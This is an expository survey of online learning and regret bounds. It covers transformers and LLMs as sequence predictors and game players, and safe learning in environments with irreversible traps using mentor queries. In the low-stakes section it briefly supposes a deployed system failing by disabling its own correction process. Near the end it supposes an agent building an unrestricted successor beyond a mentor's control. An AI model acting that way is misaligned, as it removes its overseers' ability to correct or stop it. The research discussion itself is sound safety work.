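A trained predictor may have learned patterns that the urn misses. Mohri and colleagues show how to keep those patterns and still guarantee low regret. After each round $s$, their procedure compares the average regret so far of the softened response to the original predictor with that of the softened response to the urn. It uses the original forecasts until the original's regret exceeds the urn's by at least

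$$\frac{\ln |A|}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{8(1+\alpha)\ln T}{s}},$$

and from then on it uses the urn's forecasts. A larger $\alpha$ makes the procedure slower to switch.

If the sequence is drawn from the original predictor's distribution, a gap this large occurs with probability at most $|A|\,T^{-\alpha}$. The same bound applies to the *total variation distance* between the old and new predictors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of sequences. For binary sequences with 10,000 rounds and $\alpha = 1$, the distance is at most 0.0002.

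The regret bound in the paper's Theorem 3.1 is missing a factor. As printed, it contains the term $\sqrt{(1+\alpha)\log T}$, which grows with $T$ and would make the theorem empty, since payoffs between −1 and 1 can never give a regret above 2 per round. The proof divides this term by $\sqrt{T}$, and a short calculation confirms that it should. If the switch comes after round $\tau$, the original predictor has cost the learner, relative to the urn, at most about

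$$\tau\left(\frac{\ln |A|}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{8(1+\alpha)\ln T}{\tau}}\right) \le \sqrt{T}\,\ln|A| + \sqrt{8(1+\alpha)\,T\ln T}.$$

Dividing by $T$ and adding the urn's own regret gives a bound of order

$$\frac{\log(|A|\,T) + \sqrt{(1+\alpha)\log T}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

per round. For bits, 10,000 rounds and $\alpha = 1$, the total comes to about 1,460. This is sublinear, but it is 25 times Hedge's bound.

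The switch is also permanent, so an adversary can make the learner abandon a correct pattern. Suppose the original predictor has learned alternation and forecasts the opposite of the last bit. The adversary starts with about 150 ones, the learner gets nearly all of them wrong, and the procedure switches to the urn. If the sequence alternates from then on, the original predictor would make no further errors, but the urn is wrong in about half of the remaining 9,850 rounds, even though its regret against the constants stays low throughout.

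The procedure needs the learner's payoffs to compute regret. When there are only two outcomes, a variant works without them by tracking regret for a grid of scoring rules that together cover every decision problem.

### A predictor with a limited context

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can use only a limited number of recent tokens, its *context length* $L$. Restarting Hedge every $L$ rounds fits within this limit and keeps the regret per round to order $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is the best possible. But Mohri and colleagues prove that for some predictors with context length $L = T/2$, any replacement with the same context length either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in total variation or has regret above 1/24 per round on some sequence.

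The proof uses de Bruijn sequences, circular strings that contain every string of $L$ bits exactly once. For $L = 3$, one example is 00010111. Each triple is followed by a fixed bit in the circle, such as 1 after 000 and 0 after 001. The original predictor starts with $L$ random bits, then always outputs the bit that follows the last $L$ bits in the circle. An adversary can start the same way but always output the opposite bit. Under both rules, every string of $L$ bits is equally likely to fill the window at any time, so the window's contents don't show which rule produced them.

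The replacement must therefore make the same forecast in both cases. Let $a$ be the share of $L$-bit strings after which it gives the circle's next bit a probability of at least 2/3. On these strings it does badly against the opposite rule, and its expected regret there is at least $a/3 - 1/4$. On the other strings it departs from the original, so the distance between them is at least $(1-a)/3$. These lower bounds add up to 1/12, so the regret, the distance, or both must be at least 1/24.

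A slightly longer window helps because it contains some complete steps that the predictor can check against the rule. With $\Delta$ extra tokens, Mohri and colleagues run the switching procedure from each of $\Delta$ starting points in the window and average the guesses. The distance from the original is at most $\Delta^{-\alpha}$, and the regret per round is of order $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are large. For a million rounds, 10,000 extra tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the bound is about 0.16 per round. One advantage of a limited window is that a bad stretch eventually drops out of it, so the switch to the urn is no longer permanent.

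### What three small transformers learned

Mohri and colleagues prove that four extra layers are enough for a transformer to carry out the switching procedure approximately. To see whether training can produce this behaviour, they trained three small transformers, each with three layers and a context length of 1,024, on different sets of bit sequences:

- The *switch network* saw sequences in which each of the first 512 bits was 1 with probability 1/3 and each of the last 512 with probability 2/3.
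- The *urn network* saw sequences in which the probability of a 1 was always the frequency of ones so far.
- The *robust network* saw the switch network's data and an additional set of urn sequences. The researchers kept an urn sequence only if the switch network's regret on it exceeded $1.5/\sqrt{t}$ per round at some round $t$, and they trained only on the part after that point.

They then measured regret on eight random sources. In two, the probability switched midway, in opposite directions. In two others it was constant at 1/3 or 2/3, and in the remaining four it rose and fell periodically. The urn network and the robust network had vanishing regret on all eight. On the source that the switch network had trained on, the switch and robust networks both had a regret of about −0.16 per round.

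The negative figure is what a learner that knows about the switch should get. If it guesses 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, it is wrong a third of the time, while the better constant is wrong slightly less than half the time, which gives an expected regret of −0.155. A learner that follows running counts cannot achieve this, because zeros remain ahead for nearly the whole sequence and it keeps guessing 0 for most of the second half, when two thirds of the bits are ones. But a learner that knew only this switch would have a regret of about +0.18 on the source that switches in the other direction. The robust network does well on both sources, so it must have learned both patterns and some way of choosing between them.

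| Network | Pattern it learned | Average distance per token from the switch network |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, trained again from another random start | The change in frequencies at the midpoint | 0.016 |
| Robust | The change at the midpoint, and running counts when that fails | 0.020 |
| Urn | Running counts | 0.153 |

These distances compare forecasts for the next bit on the switch network's own data. An exact urn would be about 0.13 away from the true probabilities, so the urn network's 0.153 is close to what running counts alone would give.

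The theorem's guarantee applies to whole sequences, where the match is much worse. The total variation distance between the robust network and the switch network was 0.76, compared with 0.42 between two switch networks and 1.00 for the urn network. Small differences per token add up over 1,024 tokens. The regret results are also weaker than the theorem's guarantee, because all eight sources generated independent bits with probabilities fixed in advance, so none reacted to the network's forecasts.

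### Language models as online learners

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models that had no special training for the task. In each round, a model received the past losses of every action and had to state a probability for each action. The prompt did not mention regret. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, all now several generations old.

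Most games lasted 25 rounds. To judge whether regret was sublinear, the researchers fitted a power of the round number $t$ to it and checked whether the exponent was below 1. With two actions and random losses, GPT-4's exponent was about 0.65. It was 0.55 when the losses followed a linear trend and 0.35 when they followed a sine wave. The exponents of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two open models were between 0.72 and 0.99. When copies of GPT-4 played repeated games against each other, the exponent rose from 0.63 with two players to 0.80 with four. GPT-4o's regret still looked sublinear after 500 rounds of random losses when it was given summed losses instead of the full history.

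GPT-4 also did well on a sequence in which the better action alternates every round, which makes a learner that follows the leader wrong nearly every time. It detected the alternation and had negative regret. In another test, the losses alternated up to some round and then stayed constant. GPT-4 beat standard no-regret algorithms when it was given the full history, but did much worse than those algorithms when it was given only each action's total loss, because totals do not preserve the order of the losses.

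Two other sequences defeated it:

- In *noisy alternation*, the better action still alternated, but its loss fell from 10 to 1 over the 25 rounds, while the worse action's loss varied randomly between 9 and 10. The exponents for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were about 2.
- In the *adaptive* test, the researchers waited for the model's probabilities and then assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. The exponents were 1.13 and 1.08. For a model that is certain of its choices, this is the diagonal sequence, and its regret after 25 rounds is at least 125.

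Because the losses are bounded, regret cannot keep growing with an exponent above 1, and 25 rounds are too few to determine its long-run growth. Follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge, has provably sublinear regret, but its fitted exponent on noisy alternation was 0.98. The adaptive test is stronger evidence because the same algorithm had an exponent of 0.51 there.

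Park and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the successes. If the training text contains noisy descriptions of decision problems along with the right choices, and the noise is Gaussian, the best next-token predictor essentially follows Hannan's strategy of adding random noise to past losses. They call this explanation highly hypothetical because the developers have not published the training data.

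They also propose training a model on regret directly. To compute their *regret-loss*, they sample sequences of losses, measure the model's regret on each and give extra weight to the highest values, so training needs no examples of correct actions. For a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, they prove that minimizing one version of this loss yields a known no-regret algorithm, which bases each decision on the sum of past losses. Small transformers trained this way had much lower regret than GPT-4 on the two sequences where GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret.

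Training on regret does not necessarily teach a model to recognize more patterns. The algorithm in the proof favours the action with the lower total loss so far, so it would miss the alternating pattern that GPT-4 recognized without regret training.

### Newer models in matching pennies

A model that faces an adversary needs to be unpredictable as well as observant. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Joshua Foster, 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models. The models played single rounds of matching pennies, each in a new conversation. In one version, a player who matches the opponent on one particular side wins eight times the base prize. In equilibrium that player should still choose each side half the time, because the player's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the opponent's payoffs. When they reasoned before answering, all six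 models chose the side with the larger prize in 95% to 99.7% of rounds. Human players in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time.

When both sides had the same payoff, the models nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360 rounds. Foster listed each action first equally often, so the models chose each one about half the time, as the equilibrium requires. But an opponent who knew the order in the prompt could have predicted almost every choice.

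In many of the replies Foster read, the model worked out the correct probabilities and then argued for a single action. Yang and Zhang (2025) had already found in *Failure to Mix* that models can derive the right strategy for a similar game yet fail to carry it out.

The models produced a different pattern when they were shown their own past choices. Asked to choose between two letters with equal probability ten times in a row, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, so always guessing the opposite of the last letter would predict them with the same accuracy. Gemma 4, one of the open-weight models, chose each letter exactly five times in each of its 48 sequences, so anyone who had seen nine choices would know the tenth.

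Giving the models a random number generator largely solved this problem, bringing every model close to the probabilities specified in the instructions. In the game, however, some models often did not use it. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by studying half of a model's choices and playing the best reply to the other half. The opponent could earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four models, but its gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna was indistinguishable from zero. This opponent does not adapt during play, and Foster leaves open whether one that does would learn to exploit the models.

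### Which patterns models find in an opponent

Rock-paper-scissors against a programmed opponent can show which patterns a model has detected, because the experimenter knows the opponent's rule. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games against 15 bots and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same bots. Seven bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats the player's last one, 90% of the time. The other eight used patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one and played the move that beats it.

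Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did and found the simpler rules sooner. Neither the models nor the people did much better than chance against the fixed bot with the most complex rule. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, got worse as its games went on. It and the human players won less often against the two hardest adaptive bots than random play would have, so the bots were exploiting them. The other three models won only slightly more often against those bots than random play would have.

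Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's moves. The program for humans models its opponent by counting how often each move has appeared. The Gemini programs count how often each move follows each other move, and the GPT 5.1 program uses a still larger table. The difference matters against a bot that usually goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each move appears a third of the time, so overall counts don't help predict the next move, while a table of successive moves predicts it with about 90% confidence. The program for humans can still beat such a bot because it separately learns which replies have worked after each pair of moves. The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict a player's choices without matching the process that produces them.

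### Learning pseudorandom generators

Some transformers learn far less obvious patterns if their training data contain enough examples. A *linear congruential generator* produces each number from the last by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m,$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after division by $m$. With $a = 5$, $c = 3$, $m = 16$ and a start at 1, the sequence begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. It looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, so the last binary digit is 1010... The last two digits together repeat every four steps, and the whole sequence repeats every 16.

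*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers trained on many such generators can predict sequences with values of $a$, $c$ and $m$ that never appeared in training. The network first estimates $m$ from the numbers it has seen, then uses the prime factors of $m$ to split each number into digits, some of which follow short cycles like the ones above. Its success on new parameters shows that it learned a method for the whole family of generators rather than memorizing sequences. The researchers identified this method by examining the network's internal structure, since regret figures alone could not have revealed it.

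Permuted congruential generators scramble each number before output to hide these cycles. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), a single network trained on several kinds of these generators predicted the next output with over 90% accuracy after seeing 512 outputs. Networks that specialized in one kind came close to 100% after 128 outputs. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can also reproduce the Mersenne Twister, a more elaborate generator. The proof sets the weights by hand, so it doesn't show whether training would find them.

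All of this is consistent with the theory of secure pseudorandom generators, whose output no efficient learner can predict. Attacks on congruential generators existed long before transformers, and the permuted ones in the experiment had a state of only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values.

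## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A regret bound scales with the largest loss a single round can cause, which the examples so far have mostly set to 1. With two rules and 10,000 rounds, Hedge is expected to make at most 59 more errors than the better rule. If each error causes a loss of 1, the expected excess loss is at most 59. A learner that makes only one excess error has a better error count, but if that error causes a loss of 10,000, its excess loss is about 170 times as large.

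If the loss in any round can reach 10,000 instead of 1, Hedge's regret bound grows by the same factor, to 589,000 over 10,000 rounds. The average bound per round falls to 1 only after about 35 million rounds. A finite limit on the number of bad rounds, such as uniform-PAC provides, does not help, because the few errors it permits may occur in the rounds with the largest losses.

### The low-stakes argument

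AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2021 that an online regret bound is enough when the stakes are low, meaning that no small set of decisions matters much. His argument concerns a machine-learning system that its developers keep retraining during use.

Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system outputs $y$ in round $t$ and makes ideal decisions from then on. If $y_t^*$ is the ideal output and $y_t$ the actual one, the decision costs $U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)$. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes an ideal decision in the next round, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$ in expectation. Adding up the rounds, the intermediate terms cancel:

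$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

The total shortfall is therefore a sum of amounts, one per decision, as in ordinary online learning. If no decision can add more than $\rho$, and the system can learn from each round $k$ rounds after it, the shortfall should be of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. When new kinds of input appear, the system may decide badly until retraining has adapted it to them. The bound covers that period too if some model in the comparison class handles both the old inputs and the new ones.

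With $\rho = 1$, $k = 10$ and a million rounds, the shortfall is of order 10,000, or 0.01 per round. With $\rho = 10{,}000$, it is of order 100 million. The bound is then useless if an ordinary round is worth about 1, because the shortfall is a hundred times the value of all the rounds combined.

The proof requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Christiano expects these networks to behave as if a similar bound held, at least relative to the best model that training can find. The argument also requires feedback that reflects the true losses, some of which may not be known for years.

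Christiano also notes that the guarantee covers only average performance over a long sequence. After deployment, a system can do arbitrarily badly until its developers add corrective data. If it fails by disabling the correction process, those data never arrive. A single decision can then destroy the whole value of the future, and the bound does not rule this out because it is larger than the total possible loss.

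A good record in training does not rule this out, because a regret bound lets an early lead offset later failures.

### Environments with traps

In standard online prediction, the learner and the comparison rules face the same sequence, so an early error does not put the learner in a worse position than the rules. This no longer holds when the learner's actions change the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the learner must choose between two actions. One leads to a state that gives high reward forever and the other to a state that gives low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

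Suppose the reward in each round is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. Whatever probabilities the learner uses, it enters Hell with probability at least one half under one of the two arrangements. Its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is then at least about 5,000, all of it from one choice. The learner finds out at once that it chose wrongly, but it cannot correct the mistake because no action leads out of Hell.

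Theorems about learning by trial and error exclude mistakes that cannot be undone by assumption. Some assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, and others that it returns to the starting state at regular intervals. A third approach scores the comparison policy on the states that the learner actually reached. A learner in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. This measure ignores the mistake that led there, just as ordinary regret ignores how tit-for-tat would have responded to different moves.

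Exploring more does not solve the problem of irreversible mistakes. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter showed in 2021 that an agent that eventually becomes optimal in every environment of a very general class must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it (reported in Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*). An agent that explores less may avoid such mistakes but never discover the best policy.

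### Learning from a mentor

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it if it can ask someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees an input $x_t$ in each round and either acts or queries a mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy and, when queried, shows the agent the action that policy would take. The payoff $\mu_t$ of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

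The agent tries to maximize the *product* of the payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. For example, an agent with a risk of 0.001 in every round falls short of a perfectly safe mentor by an average of only 0.001 per round. But over 10,000 rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. To keep the total risk at 1%, it would need a risk of about one in a million per round.

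Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a goal. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as the planned number of rounds $T$ grows. This is possible because the agent knows $T$ and can be more careful in a longer game. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor to go to zero, since an agent that always asks would trivially match the mentor.

To use an answer again, the agent must be able to apply it to similar inputs. The paper assumes *local generalization*: if $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

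$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Borrowing the mentor's action from an input at distance 0.01 thus costs at most $0.01L$ in safety.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and an adversary divides that range into 10,000 equal sections and tosses a coin to choose the safe action in each. The other action has a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of the section to $L/20{,}000$ in the middle. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million rounds learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. If $L = 1$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, every agent whose query rate goes to zero has a worst-case regret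 that approaches 1, the maximum.

### When both regret and queries vanish

The further assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online game. For two actions, a finite Littlestone dimension is enough. A finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers, is also enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input rather than the input itself, and cannot concentrate it too much on any small region.

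The algorithm combines Hedge with a test of familiarity:

1. Hedge proposes an action, using a finite list of policies that approximates the class.
2. If the agent has a record of the mentor choosing this action for a sufficiently similar input, it follows the proposal. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and records it.
3. The agent also asks in some randomly chosen rounds and updates Hedge's weights with those answers.

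For numbers between 0 and 1, the difference between two products is at most the sum of the differences between their corresponding factors. The agent's regret is therefore at most the number of wrong actions times the greatest harm any one of them can do. Hedge keeps the number of wrong actions low because the mentor's policy, which is right by definition, is in the class. The familiarity test limits the harm from each wrong action because the agent acts alone only when a similar input has the same recorded action.

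With $n$-dimensional inputs and a suitable threshold for similarity, the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms and problem-dependent factors. The regret and the query rate both go to zero, but more slowly as the dimension rises, as the table shows. The table omits the constants and logarithms, so its figures show only the trend.

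| Dimension of the input | Regret for a million rounds | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

Local generalization can make a problem easier than ordinary prediction. Suppose a mentor shuts down a machine whenever the pressure, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds an unknown threshold. In ordinary prediction, an adversary can make a deterministic learner wrong in every round, as with the scale whose threshold could be any real number. With local generalization, those errors do less harm as the inputs approach the threshold.

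Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for such cases. With a million rounds and $L = 1$, the agent can divide the range into 20,000 intervals and ask once in each interval it encounters. It reuses the answer for up to 50 rounds, then splits the interval in half and asks again. Only intervals that contain the threshold can produce errors. The first such interval adds at most $50/20{,}000 = 0.0025$ to the regret, the half that contains the threshold adds at most half as much, and so on, so the total stays below 0.005. The agent asks in at most 10% of the rounds, whatever inputs the adversary chooses.

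### Earning reward as well as staying safe

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish little. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with traps, without resets and with a vanishing rate of queries. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, this comparison correctly gives the agent a regret of nearly $T$.

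The proof treats any departure from the mentor's course as a possible catastrophe. It assumes that replacing the mentor's action with one from a similar state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. If the agent's total shortfall in the catastrophe problem, now measured as a sum, is at most $R$ for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, its shortfall in reward is at most $(T+1)R$. For $R = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, that is about 100, or 0.01 per round. The total risk has to go to zero because a constant risk of entering a trap could lose the agent a constant share of all future reward.

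The regret and the number of queries are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to similar factors. Two 2019 papers, one by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues and one by Vanessa Kosoy, gave regret guarantees with outside help, but only for finitely many states. The newer result allows infinitely many states, so it holds even if the agent never sees the same state twice.

### Objections to the assumptions

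The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about similar inputs. If a single wrong action can be fatal however close the input is to a familiar one, the guarantee fails even for a simple class with random inputs. In the proof, the mentor acts differently in one narrow interval, which an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help will probably miss. A sudden jump in risk may also mean that the measure of distance is poor. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly at 3 millimetres, the two spots would have to be far apart in a good representation.

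The agent must be able to compute the distance to the nearest relevant example, though it does not need to know $L$ or the representation. The paper compares this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The agent also needs to know the policy class, and the list of policies that approximates it may be too large to compute with.

The agent is guaranteed only to do no worse than its mentor, which need not be optimal. If the mentor eventually causes a catastrophe, the agent may cause one too. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Both agents need someone available to answer them, which may be impractical when many systems are in use.

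### Caution without a measure of distance

Ebtekar and Cohen replace distance with a universal mixture of computable environments. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the mixture includes environments that give rewards as low as $-L$. The designer now chooses $L$. The agent maximizes expected reward, with later rewards counting for less, and hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to make the agent hand over control.

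The agent is this cautious about new events because some programs match the past exactly but give $-L$ forever once such an event occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a program of $K$ bits can recognize an event, and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes the event by its own choice before a mentor does.

The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often. A second theorem shows that, in the long run, the agent does nearly as well as the best mentor in almost all rounds. This theorem compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation. An agent already in a trap could therefore still satisfy it, so the safety theorem has to rule out the trap.

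Protection against more complex events requires more help. The bound on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to $L$, so it doubles with every extra bit of $K$. If $L = 2^{20}$, a reward one round later counts for 90% as much, and the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the bound is about 730 million. The agent is also uncomputable, and it avoids harmless new events as well as dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

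### Caution without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a reward of zero. If it acts, it follows an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy has a positive reward at one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

If the inputs are random and their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward function, from that action alone. If every input is about $T$ away, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, because acting even once may lose about $LT$ and always abstaining may forgo a reward of 1 in every round.

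Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a distance of about $\ln T$ from the familiar input, because acting farther away might cause larger losses. For 10,000 rounds and $L = 1$, a single action therefore cannot cause a loss much greater than 9. The algorithm also divides this region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once the evidence shows that acting there is harmful.

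The agent's expected regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it can abstain often. If the chance of an input at distance $r$ or more is $1/r$, the agent abstains in about 11% of 10,000 rounds and still in about 7% of a million. The guarantee does not cover inputs chosen by an adversary. The model also contains no true trap, because a loss of any fixed size becomes negligible per round if the game is long enough.
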